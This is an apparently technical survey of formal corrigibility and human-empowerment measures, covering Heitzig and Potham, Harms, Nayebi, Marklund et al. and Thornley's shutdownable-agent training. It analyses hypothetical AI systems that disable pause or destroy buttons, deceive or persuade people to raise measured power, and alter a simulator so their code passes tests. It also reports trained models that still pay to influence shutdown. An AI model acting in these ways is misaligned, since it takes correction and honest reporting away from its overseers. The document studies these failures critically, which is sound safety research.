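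The AI treats a destroy button differently from a pause button because destruction is permanent. Suppose a human can reach 100 goals with the AI's help, the discount factor is 0.99, and the AI expects to be paused 1% of the time. If she would press the destroy button with probability 1% at each step, the AI always disables it. At 0.1%, the AI keeps the button only if she could reach at least 92 goals without its help.

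The pause button is less secure than this conclusion suggests. These added calculations show the largest share of time that the AI can expect to spend paused and still keep the pause button, with the destroy button disabled:

| Goals she can reach without the AI | Goals with the AI | If the button adds one goal (2025) | If the button adds one bit (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 100 | 9% | Any |
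| 50 | 100 | 1% | Any |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02% | 1% |

The two versions differ because adding one bit doubles the number of goals. The 2026 proof states power in bits but uses the 2025 formula for numbers of goals, so the last column reworks the formula in bits. The 2025 paper reports that, with a 1% chance of each button press, the AI disables both buttons only if the human could reach about one goal without the AI. But solving the equations in the 2026 proof gives about 49 goals.

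Under either version, the AI tolerates fewer pauses the more useful it is. An AI that people depended on for almost everything would have the strongest reason to disable its pause button. To reduce such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if there were a small chance that it would break down or even start to minimise human power.

### Is this agent corrigible?

Heitzig and Potham think corrigibility emerges from their objective. They list it among the agent's desirable behaviours, along with asking for confirmation before making irreversible changes. They also say that the agent would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. It would refuse only when this increased total human power, so they are not sure that people should object.

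Under the 2015 definition, however, the agent is not corrigible, because it has a reason to prevent people from pressing the button. Whether the agent lets people stop it depends on its own estimate of how much they need it. If its model of the world is wrong and it overestimates its usefulness, it will disable the button when people most need to correct it. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

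The measure also has no equivalent of Harms's similarity term, so, like channel capacity, it does not penalise persuasion in the shutdown game. Changing a person's mind leaves the AI's score unchanged, so the AI will do it whenever it helps with something else.

The AI also does not have to take Alice's orders in the way Harms intended. In the model, her goals affect the world only through her actions, so her facial expression has to count as an action. If her servants ignored what she said but read her face perfectly, this measure would give her the full log<sub>2</sub> 3 bits for three dishes, whereas Harms's measure gave her 0.

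The AI would refuse some orders. In another example, a person asks for a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she could otherwise reach 100 goals, the AI gives her the pill only if it thinks the chance she'll take it is below about one in a million at each step. Many people would welcome that refusal, but it comes from the AI's view of what keeps her powerful, and she can't overrule it.

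Heitzig and Potham mention a more modest use of the measure, as a limit on an AI that otherwise assists its principal. The AI could do what the principal asked as long as it did not expect total human power to fall in the long run. This would let the AI follow more orders, though it would still judge when the limit applied.

### False beliefs and leftover power

The agent may also deceive people. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two people who each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4, and if both defect, with probability 1/6. If only one defects, the defector always succeeds and the other person succeeds with probability 1/3.

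When both people have correct beliefs about each other, one defects and the other cooperates. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, total power is about −3.3 bits. But if the AI convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, because they prefer a 1/3 chance to a 1/6 chance. Total power rises to −1.8 bits, so the AI gains by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what they actually do, although they also think the better result might justify the deception.

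They admit that the AI could gain power without seeking it. Suppose it opens a series of boxes containing switches. Each switch controls some part of the world, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of them. The AI hands over the switches people can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would only delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do, and it will use its own switches if it needs them to open the next box.

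Some of the switches might destroy the world. Soft maximisation gives every action some probability, so an AI that holds such a switch may eventually press it. Once dangerous switches are common enough, the expected loss from opening another box outweighs the gain, and the best policy is to stop. A softer maximiser reaches that point sooner, but is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest that the AI should plan as if it will make many mistakes later, and then choose its actions more strictly than the plan assumed.

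## Why the exact measures cannot be computed at scale

Harms warned when he published his formula that his measures are "computationally intractable at scale", but he did not say which part of the calculation makes them intractable. Scoring a single policy means drawing many pairs of value functions from the reference distribution *Q* and predicting, for each pair, what orders people with those values would give and what would happen next. The similarity term requires further predictions, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each policy.

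If each draw takes a second, scoring one policy with 10,000 draws takes nearly three hours, and scoring a million policies takes about 317 years on one computer. Random sampling keeps the number of draws manageable, and a good search method doesn't have to score every policy. But a faster computer doesn't make the predictions inside each draw more accurate.

### Averaging over possible values

At Queen Alice's dinner, each of three dishes has a whole-number value from −100 to 100, so *Q* contains 201³, or about 8.1 million, value functions. With ten dishes it contains about 10<sup>23</sup>. Computing Power requires comparing pairs of value functions, and a computer that checked a million pairs a second would need about two years for three dishes and more than 10<sup>32</sup> years for ten.

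Sampling avoids this. The error of an average over random pairs depends on how much the results vary and how many pairs we draw, but not on how many pairs exist. These added calculations assume obedient servants and a person who never orders the wrong dish:

| Dishes | Value functions in *Q* | Power | Typical error with 10,000 random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8.1 million | 50 | 0.5 |
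| 10 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 82 | 0.6 |

The number of value functions grows by a factor of more than 10<sup>16</sup>, and the error hardly changes.

Sampling works less well when a policy's worst behaviour depends on a rare draw. If we drop the subtraction from power and use a thousand value functions, obedience scores only 0.2 points higher than the world-ruining policy. That whole difference comes from the one pair in a thousand in which the two value functions are the same. A sample of 1,000 pairs contains no such pair 37% of the time. The two policies then tie, so we can't tell from the sample which one is safe, even though it estimates both scores very accurately.

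No program can calculate the simplicity weights in Harms's preferred *Q* exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that computes each value function. To find that program, we would have to run all the shorter ones and see what they produce, but no general method can tell us whether a program that is still running will ever stop (the halting problem). We can therefore discover that a value function is simpler than we thought, but we can't usually confirm that we have found its shortest description.

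In practice, designers could choose a small language for describing values, list every description up to some length and give shorter descriptions more weight. The weights are then easy to calculate, but they depend on the language. If the language has a single word for "paperclip" but needs a page to define "fair", the measure will give far more weight to people who want paperclips than to people who want fairness.

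### Predicting people with other values

Each draw requires a prediction of what Alice would order if she had different values. Watching the real Alice does not provide one.

Suppose she orders pizza nine nights in ten and each of the other two dishes one night in twenty. At least three explanations fit these orders perfectly, and they lead to different values of her power:

| Explanation | What she would usually order if cake were her favourite | Power if servants bring what she orders | Power if servants always bring something else |
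| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She usually orders the dish she likes best | Cake | 43 | −21 |
| She usually orders the dish she likes least | Her least favourite dish | −43 | 21 |
| She orders from habit, whatever she likes | Pizza | 0 | 0 |

An AI that accepted the explanation in the middle row would train the servants to disobey her, expecting this to empower her.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this ambiguity. "She orders what she likes least" is about as simple as "she orders what she likes best". We reject the first because we know what it is like to want a pizza, and that knowledge doesn't come from the data. Watching her face as she eats would help only if we assumed that people smile at food they like.

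Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem because they never estimate a person's actual goal. But they still have to settle what the three explanations disagree about when they model how a person would pursue each possible goal. In their 2025 version, the model mixes habit with a tendency to choose better actions more often. They suggest estimating from observation how reliably a person chooses well, but that estimate makes sense only if she is trying to choose well.

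Experiments would settle more than observation does, but not everything. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sorts causal questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: observation (what tends to occur together), interventions, and counterfactuals. Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below it.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, as *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains it, for any causal model there is another that gives the same answers to observational questions but different answers about interventions. Except in special cases, two models can also give the same answers about every intervention but different answers about counterfactuals. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits Bareinboim and colleagues with proving that, for almost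 all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers about interventions or counterfactuals.

Suppose that experimenters could randomly give each volunteer a taste for either cake or pizza, and that half of each group then ordered cake. (Nobody can do this, and it would be grossly manipulative.) One explanation is that half of people always order cake and the rest always order pizza, regardless of taste. Another is that half order what they like and the rest order the opposite. If each volunteer takes part only once, the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, however many volunteers it has.

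Suppose a favourite dish is worth 100, the other dish is worth 0, and the servants are obedient. If everybody orders from habit, everybody's power is 0. If half the people are contrary, their power is −50 and everybody else's is 50. The average is 0 in both cases, so the experiment gets the average right. But an AI that could recognise contrary people could raise their power to 50 by swapping their dishes, while no such swap would help people who order from habit. Harms's definition varies a person's values while holding everything about her past fixed, so the power it assigns her depends on which explanation is true of her.

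These theorems concern what data can establish without assumptions. Scientists often answer counterfactual questions by assuming something about the mechanism. In the dinner example, it is fairly safe to assume that people mostly order what they like. That assumption is much less safe for *Q*, because most of the value functions in it do not belong to any real person. For example, nobody values only an even number of paperclips, so researchers cannot use observation or experiment to check a prediction of what such a person would tell an AI to do.

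### Estimating how much values have changed

The similarity term compares the principal's values with the values she would have if the AI did nothing, and only one of these situations occurs. With the quantum coin in Harms's one-minute version, the first idle minute would come after about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> years on average, so the AI would have to rely entirely on its own model of an idle minute. If the coin stopped the AI one minute in a thousand, about every 17 hours there would be an idle minute to study.

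Even with plenty of data on both situations, there is a limit to what we can prove from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method gives a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution, that bound cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if independent.

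Suppose that none of 1,000 people who have never met the AI has a certain craving, and that the AI then gives the craving to everyone. KL is ln(1/*p*), where *p* is how common the craving would have been without the AI. From this sample, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3 in 1,000, and so that KL is at least 5.8. If *p* is really 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>, KL is 27.6, but the sample is too small to establish this. Even a sample of a million people without the craving would raise the lower bound only to 12.7, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

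This limit matters little for sim, which is below 0.003, and so close to 0, whichever figure is right. It matters more for Turner's measure of corrigibility in bits. If the bound were exactly ln *N*, proving that a person has 100 bits of influence over an AI's policy would take 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, samples. With a different constant that figure would change, but the number of samples would still grow exponentially with the number of bits.

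The limit applies only if we assume nothing about the distribution. In the example of the terminal with 100 cosmetic settings, an engineer who knows that the settings work independently can try each one a few dozen times and confirm all 100 bits in an afternoon.

A safety check must instead guarantee that KL is small, which samples alone can't do. Suppose the principal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring some strange value under the AI's policy, but would have had a 10<sup>−300</sup> chance without the AI. This difference adds about 0.68 to KL and roughly halves sim, yet a sample of 1,000 cases misses the strange value 37% of the time. If the baseline chance were smaller still, an even rarer change could reduce sim by the same amount. Harms assumes that every value function always has some chance of occurring but sets no minimum, so designers would have to choose one to guarantee anything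 about sim.

Sim also shrinks as the description of a person's values becomes more detailed. If her values have several independent aspects, their KL divergences add up. In these added figures, the AI changes each aspect from an even split to about 57/43, which contributes 0.01 to KL:

| Independent aspects | KL | sim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |

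Each change in the last row is modest, but together they wipe out the score. Empowerment can't make up for this, because Harms's bounded scale for values also limits power. An AI using the most detailed description would avoid almost all contact with its principal, while one using a coarse description could chat to her freely.

Sampling error alone can have the same effect. Suppose the AI changes nothing, but we estimate each of the 1,000 aspects from 100 cases with the AI and 100 without it. Chance differences between the two samples add about 0.01 to the estimated KL for each aspect, so the total is again about 10 and sim appears to be 0.00005. Statisticians can correct for this because they know the average size of the error, but the corrected total is still typically off by about 0.45, which makes sim wrong by a factor of about 1.6. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the remaining error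 is negligible. The estimate therefore requires a lot of data, but not a prohibitive amount, as long as someone can say what the aspects are and which of them are independent.

Channel capacity also requires a search for the best way to use the channel. Heitzig and Potham call the capacity hard to compute and the search non-convex, meaning that a method that makes only small improvements can stop before it reaches the best answer. For a single choice with known probabilities, the search does not have this problem, and a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the answer. The difficulty comes from the number of alternatives. Someone with four possible actions at each of 20 steps has about 10<sup>12</sup> sequences to choose from. Turner's measure starts from whole policies, and a person who can respond in two ways to each of 30 situations has about a billion of them.

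### Maximising a product

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the quantity to maximise is a sum of rewards. The value of a situation is then the reward now plus the value of whatever comes next, so the learner can improve one step at a time. Harms's score instead multiplies two quantities that each depend on the whole policy. For example, the value of empowering the principal a little more on Tuesday depends on how much the policy changes her values over the whole period.

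With sim = exp(−KL), a small change in policy affects the score as follows:

change in score = sim × (change in empowerment − empowerment × change in KL)

The current level of empowerment therefore sets the weight of the penalty for changing the principal's values. In the earlier example, an AI can reach an empowerment of 100 if the principal trusts it and 20 if she doesn't, and without interference the two attitudes are equally likely. At a 60% chance of trust, empowerment is 68, and one more percentage point adds 0.8. That point also raises KL by about 0.004, which is multiplied by 68 to give a penalty of 0.28, so the AI gains by increasing her trust further. At 90%, the next point still adds 0.8 but the penalty is about 2, so the AI does better to influence her less.

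An ordinary learner could handle the problem if the penalty or bonus for each outcome stayed fixed. Its reward would include a penalty each time the principal ended up with values that the policy had made more common, and a bonus each time she ended up with values it had made rarer. If the policy gives trust a 60% chance, the penalty for trust is 68 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 12, and the bonus for distrust is 68 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 15. These amounts are correct only for the current policy, so the reward for the same outcome changes as the learner changes its behaviour.

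Researchers often call objectives of this kind general utilities, and they have methods for optimising them. The usual method replaces the objective with an ordinary reward that is accurate near the current policy, solves that problem, and then recalculates the reward at the new policy. Starting from an even split in the example, the penalty is 60 and the best response is a 79% chance of trust. That raises the penalty to 83, which lowers the best response to 72%. The next round gives 74%, and further rounds converge on the maximum, between 73% and 74%.

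If designers treat the counterfactual draws as simulated episodes with known probabilities, empowerment is an average over episodes, like any other expected return. Wherever empowerment is positive, the logarithm of the score then has a single peak over all random mixtures of policies, and the method's cautious steps are guaranteed to lead to it. This guarantee doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network, where learning can stall below the peak, but ordinary reinforcement learning has the same limitation. The product therefore makes optimisation less convenient but isn't a fundamental barrier to it.

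Noisy estimates of KL from small batches of data make sim too high on average. Suppose the true KL is 0.69, so that sim is 0.5, and a noisy estimate is equally likely to give 0 or 1.39. The estimate of KL is right on average, but the resulting values of sim are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. More noise increases the overestimate. An optimiser would therefore tend to favour policies whose effects on people's values are hard to measure.

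Estimating both factors from the same batch introduces another error. If half the batches give estimates of 100 for empowerment and 0.5 for sim, and the other half give 20 and 1, the average product is 35, but the product of the averages is 60 × 0.75 = 45. Using separate batches for the two factors removes this error but not the overestimate of sim. Larger batches reduce both errors.

### Searching through policies

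In the dinner example, a program can find the best policy with only 1,000 comparisons, even though there are 10<sup>100</sup> policies. If the servants can see which of ten dishes Alice likes best and hear which of the ten she orders, a policy must specify which of ten dishes to serve for each of the 100 combinations. Her values are already settled by the time the servants act, so sim is fixed and each choice adds separately to her power. The program can therefore choose the best dish for each combination independently.

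In the kitchen example with three dishes and spoiled food, a policy has nine entries with four options each. Thirty-six comparisons, which a laptop could make in well under a second, are enough to find the ruinous policy that led Harms to withdraw his measure. Intractability therefore doesn't explain why the flaw went unnoticed.

The search becomes hard when the AI has to act repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. If it can make ten different observations at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible histories after 20 steps, and its policy needs an entry for each. Its early actions also affect what it will find out later, so it can't choose the entries separately. Harms's rule that the AI must behave alike at times it cannot tell apart links the entries further.

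Planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete even with a limited number of steps, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. With no limit on the number of steps, no program can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given target. These worst-case results rule out a fast method that always finds the best policy, but they don't show that finding a good one is hard for any particular assistant. Robots, for example, plan with incomplete information every day, using approximate methods that work well on the problems they face.

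Heitzig and Potham designed their 2025 measure with computation in mind. If the world never returns to an earlier state, their equations have exactly one solution, which a program can find by starting from the final states and working backwards. The amount of computation grows with the number of states, people and goals. If every state counts as a possible goal, the program has to calculate 100 million capabilities for each person in a world with 10,000 states, one for each pair of state and goal. The AI also has to allow for what everyone else might want. Five people with 100 goals each have 10<sup>10</sup> combinations of goals, so the learning version of the algorithm draws combinations at random.

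The exponent ρ, which penalises uncertainty, affects how quickly long-term power can be computed. Heitzig and Potham note that their formula for it satisfies a step-by-step equation only if ρ = 1. The formula adds up a term for each step and raises the total to the power ρ. With ρ = 1, a program that has reached the second step can discard the first term. With ρ = 2, terms *a* and *b* give (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², so the effect of *b* depends on *a*. The program must then keep track of the running total, which multiplies the number of states. The choice between 1 and 2 should reflect how much people dislike uncertainty about their future power, but in practice it may depend on what is feasible to compute.

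Real worlds often return to earlier states, as when a person walks out of a room and back in. A program then has to start with a guess and improve it repeatedly. For an ordinary reward with a discount factor of 0.9, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so less than 1% is left after 44 rounds. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. It guarantees exactly one solution, which the program will approach from any starting guess.

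Heitzig and Potham report that their operator is generally not a contraction. In the first of their algorithm's two phases, the AI learns how people would pursue each goal. A person has more reason to prepare today if they expect to act sensibly tomorrow than if they expect to blunder, so more than one pattern of behaviour may be self-consistent. Heitzig and Potham prove that at least one solution exists. They expect the first phase to converge because a tabular version is known to converge under a suitable learning-rate schedule.

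Heitzig and Potham are less certain about the second phase, in which the AI learns its own policy. In this phase, what people can achieve and what the AI does depend on each other. The proof that a solution exists doesn't cover this phase, because the equations divide by quantities that can come arbitrarily close to 0, though adding a small constant would fix the proof. There is exactly one solution if the AI acts completely at random, and they conjecture that one could follow this solution as the AI gradually becomes more selective. They did something similar in their gridworld by raising the robot's selectivity from 1 to 5 during training. All five runs ended in the same behaviour, which is encouraging, but results from one small room don't show that the method converges in general.

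Adding a clock to the description of the world would restore the guarantee, because no state could then repeat. But 10,000 states over 1,000 time steps would become 10 million. The theory in the 2026 paper assumes a finite world without loops and takes the model of human behaviour as given. Heitzig and Potham warn that outside such a model, an AI's predictions will sometimes influence the events it predicts. For example, if an AI predicts that a person will never use her pause button and therefore lets it rust until it stops working, the prediction will come true.

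### Checking whether an agent ever fails

Nayebi proves that even checking a finished agent for corrigibility is impossible in general. If an attacker may have altered the agent, no program can correctly determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility in that environment.

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any computer program, we can build an agent that runs it, does nothing in the meantime, and disables its off switch if the program stops. The agent is safe exactly when the program runs forever. A checker that could determine whether any given agent is safe could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Nayebi extends the argument to checkers that can consult existing schemes for overseeing AI, such as debates between two AI systems in front of a judge.

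No general method can confirm that an agent will never disable its off switch, though if the agent is going to do so, a perfect simulation run for long enough will eventually show it. The theorem also concerns arbitrary agents, and designers can instead build one that they can prove things about, as Nayebi does with his five ranked terms. Every real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all its possible states, but even a single kilobyte has about 10<sup>2,400</sup> of them, far too many to check in practice.

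Nayebi concludes that in practice overseers must restrict which agents people may build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction. He therefore limits the question to a fixed number of steps and claims that a randomised program can then decide quickly whether the probability of a violation is exactly 0. He adds that the check can keep the agent's weights and its users' data private.

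The proof supports a weaker claim than this. The program runs many simulations, adds noise to each result for privacy, and classifies the agent as safe if the average is below 1/4. An agent that disables its off switch in 10% of runs has an average of about 0.1, so it almost always passes.

No choice of threshold would fix this. Suppose an agent contains a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no unknowns. It guesses an answer at random and disables its off switch only if the guess is right. If the puzzle has no solution, the agent never disables the switch, and if it has exactly one, the agent does so about once in 10<sup>30</sup> runs. A fast check that could distinguish these agents would give a fast way to find out whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

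Fixing the number of steps makes a useful statistical check possible. If an agent gets through 3,000 independent simulations without a violation, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 runs. Three million clean simulations lower that bound to about once in a million. An assistant that failed at that rate could still fail a thousand times in a billion conversations. The check also doesn't cover anything after the last simulated step, and Nayebi has in mind tests a few thousand tokens long (a token is roughly a word or part of a word).

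The check also catches only violations that are visible in the run where they occur, such as a disabled switch. One of Nayebi's conditions for corrigibility over several rounds requires that no move increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. A single run doesn't show an expected value, so the checker would need many more simulations at every step, half of them of a world in which the agent did nothing. Another condition requires any agents the agent creates to remain corrigible in all future rounds, which no test of fixed length can confirm.

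## What happens when an approximation is used for training

Training an assistant on one of these measures requires replacing it with a proxy that a computer can calculate. A policy can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy overestimates it, and an optimiser selects for high scores in either case. Harms advised against training on a proxy in 2024, before he knew that his formula was wrong.

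### How an optimiser finds the errors

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective, meaning that the grid shuts a section down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

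Adding some numbers to the example helps to show where the proxy goes wrong. Suppose the grid has 100 outages a year, 90 of them protective, and each does 1 unit of damage. Repairing faulty equipment prevents 5 outages. Loosening the thresholds prevents all 90 protective outages but creates a 5% chance of a collapse, which would do 10,000 units of damage and count as one more outage.

| Policy | Expected outages (proxy) | Expected cost (target) |
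| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Repair equipment | 95 | 95 |
| Loosen the thresholds | 10 | 510 |

The proxy works well for an agent that can only repair equipment. It fails once the agent can change the thresholds.

A proxy for Alice's power can fail in the same way. If designers reward her servants for the share of her orders they carry out, a clumsy servant learns to cook what she asks for, but a more capable one learns to talk her out of ordering anything difficult.

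Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a proxy is safe to maximise only if it contains an enormous amount of information about what the designers want. These are the main conditions:

- The reward depends only on the outcome, which is what they mean by "consequentialist".
- The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never update it.
- The agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly.
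- Knowing which outcomes the agent can reach reveals nothing about which are good.
- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best that a policy can do on average if it contains no information about the world or the goal. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is roughly what the designers get when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to theirs. To stay above the threshold, the proxy needs at least this many bits of information about the true goal:

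bits ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(threshold ‖ lower baseline)

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. The KL divergence compares two biased coins that land heads with the two probabilities in brackets. With a threshold of 0.5 and a lower baseline of 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes.

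Developers can easily supply 500 megabytes of data, so the argument holds only if the real figure is much larger. Marklund and colleagues think it is, because an outcome in their model is a record of everything the agent will observe. They estimate that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

The theorem depends heavily on the last condition, but real learners generalise, for example by inferring that someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, so that *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group. Their argument that *p* stays tiny assumes that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If one group were "the grid runs normally" and a capable agent could nearly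 always reach it, *p* would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

Harms's score doesn't meet the first condition, because it depends on what would have happened if the principal had held other values, but a trained model that grades records of an assistant's behaviour does. The condition about updates matters more for corrigibility, because people can still change a corrigible agent's objective.

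### How hard to push

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that maximises λ times the proxy score, minus the KL divergence between its policy and some harmless starting policy. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during training. Under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on the starting policy at some value of λ.

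In the power grid example, let the starting policy repair equipment 10% of the time, loosen the thresholds one time in a million, and otherwise do nothing. These are added calculations:

| λ | Chance of loosening the thresholds | Expected outages (proxy) | Expected cost (target) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 98.6 | 102.3 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 11.6 | 503 |

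The proxy improves all the way down the table, so developers who watched only the number of outages would have no reason to stop at 0.05. The theorem doesn't help them find that value.

### Training assistants to give people more influence

Researchers have trained agents on proxies for human influence since at least 2020, when Du and colleagues published *AvE*. They wanted an assistant that could help a person without knowing her goal, for instance by opening the doors that give her the most places to go. Computing channel capacity took too long, so they used the variance of the final states a person reaches by acting at random. They tested the method with real users. It helped, though less than an assistant that knew the goal.

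Variance measures how far apart the final states are, not how many there are. Suppose a person stands in a corridor with positions numbered from 0 to 10. If she can reach only the two ends, each equally often, the variance is 25. If she can reach all 11 positions equally often, the variance is only 10, although her channel capacity is 3.5 bits instead of 1. If a moving walkway carried her to a random end whatever she did, the variance would still be 25.

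*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) replaced variance with contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Each real pair consists of a situation and a later state from the same run. If knowing the person's action makes the real pairs easier to recognise, her action influences the future. The assistant's reward rises with the estimated influence.

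One test of the two methods was a gridworld where a person walks to a goal and the assistant moves obstacles one step at a time. On moderately and very complex versions, the contrastive method earned significantly more reward than the variance method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. A harder test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

Both proxies, however accurate, have the weaknesses of the quantity they approximate. Yang and colleagues later found that assistants trained to serve one user often disempower a bystander. Success in these experiments also means only that the person reached her goal. Nobody tries to stop the assistant or change what it does, and the same is true in Heitzig and Potham's gridworld, where a robot unlocks a door.

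### A narrower target

Elliott Thornley proposed a much easier training target, an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but not between shorter and longer runs. Here, an agent counts as preferring one run to another if it always chooses that run, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to produce this pattern. The agent plays the same gridworld many times without remembering earlier rounds. It collects coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round *i*, collecting coins worth *c* earns

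reward = λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

- λ is now a discount between 0 and 1.
- *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a run of this length.
- *k* is the number of lengths available.
- *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length.

Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of a longer run with more coins in it. The discount makes a length less rewarding each time the agent chooses it. For example, suppose there are 32 rounds, two lengths and λ = 0.9, and the agent always collects every available coin. By this report's own calculation, it earns about 15.9 in total if it always chooses the same length, and about 32.7 on average if it picks between the two at random with equal probability. Alternating would earn slightly more, 32.9, but the agent would have to remember the previous round.

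Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward has the highest possible neutrality and usefulness, the two scores described at the start in connection with Thorstad. Computing *m* may take a great deal of computation in complicated environments, but a rough estimate is enough to make the agent choose with some randomness, and the later argument relies only on that randomness.

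That argument has to explain how coin-tossing in a gridworld leads to an agent that allows shutdown. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to resist its operator would be useless. But real choices usually change only the probability of each run length, rather than fixing the length. Thornley proved in 2025 that, given some further conditions, an agent with no preference between lengths ignores those probabilities. It adds up how well each option does at each length and chooses the option with the highest total.

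Suppose an agent expects 2 coins in a short run and 10 in a long one, and each is equally likely. For 1 coin, it can raise the chance of the long run to 99%:

| Option | Short run | Long run | Ordinary expected value | Sum over lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave shutdown alone | 2 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Pay 1 coin to delay it | 1 | 9 | 8.9 | 10 |

An ordinary maximiser accepts a loss to delay shutdown, while Thornley's agent does not. If the delay involved no loss, both options would total 12 and the agent would have no reason to leave shutdown alone. Thornley's design, like Holtman's and Hudson's, therefore requires that the agent lose something by tampering.

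### Scores on unfamiliar tasks

The first experiments used simple agents that learned each gridworld separately. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices.

| Trained system | Usefulness in tests | Neutrality in tests |
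| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, PPO algorithm | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, A2C algorithm | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The networks collected 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more of the available coins than networks trained on an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random made them less prone to overfitting. The usefulness measure leaves out Thorstad's safety tax, so this isn't evidence that neutrality has no downside. A neutrality of 0.75 is also some way from an even split, since an agent with fixed odds would get that score by choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time.

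An expanded version of the work, summarised online as *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, uses two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the most relevant test so far, in which the models can pay to influence when shutdown happens. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
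| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it is the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Qwen would still give something up to influence shutdown about 30% of the time, even though the second row makes the training look almost completely successful. This is because a language model normally picks its answer at random according to its probabilities. In theory, a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown.

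Good training scores may also be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. They construct a new situation in which the agent would avoid shutdown under most of those functions. For example, shutting down might lead to one unfamiliar state, while continuing lets the agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest learned reward, the agent has a 90% chance of preferring to continue. Real training may not make all such functions equally likely, so the argument shows that a trained agent could avoid shutdown in a new situation, but not how likely this is.

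Even perfect neutrality would cover only a small part of corrigibility. The two scores don't measure whether an agent accepts a new goal, tells its principal about its mistakes, stays honest about matters unrelated to shutdown, or obeys instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction but let its run lengths vary at random could get a perfect neutrality score.

### Examples instead of a formula

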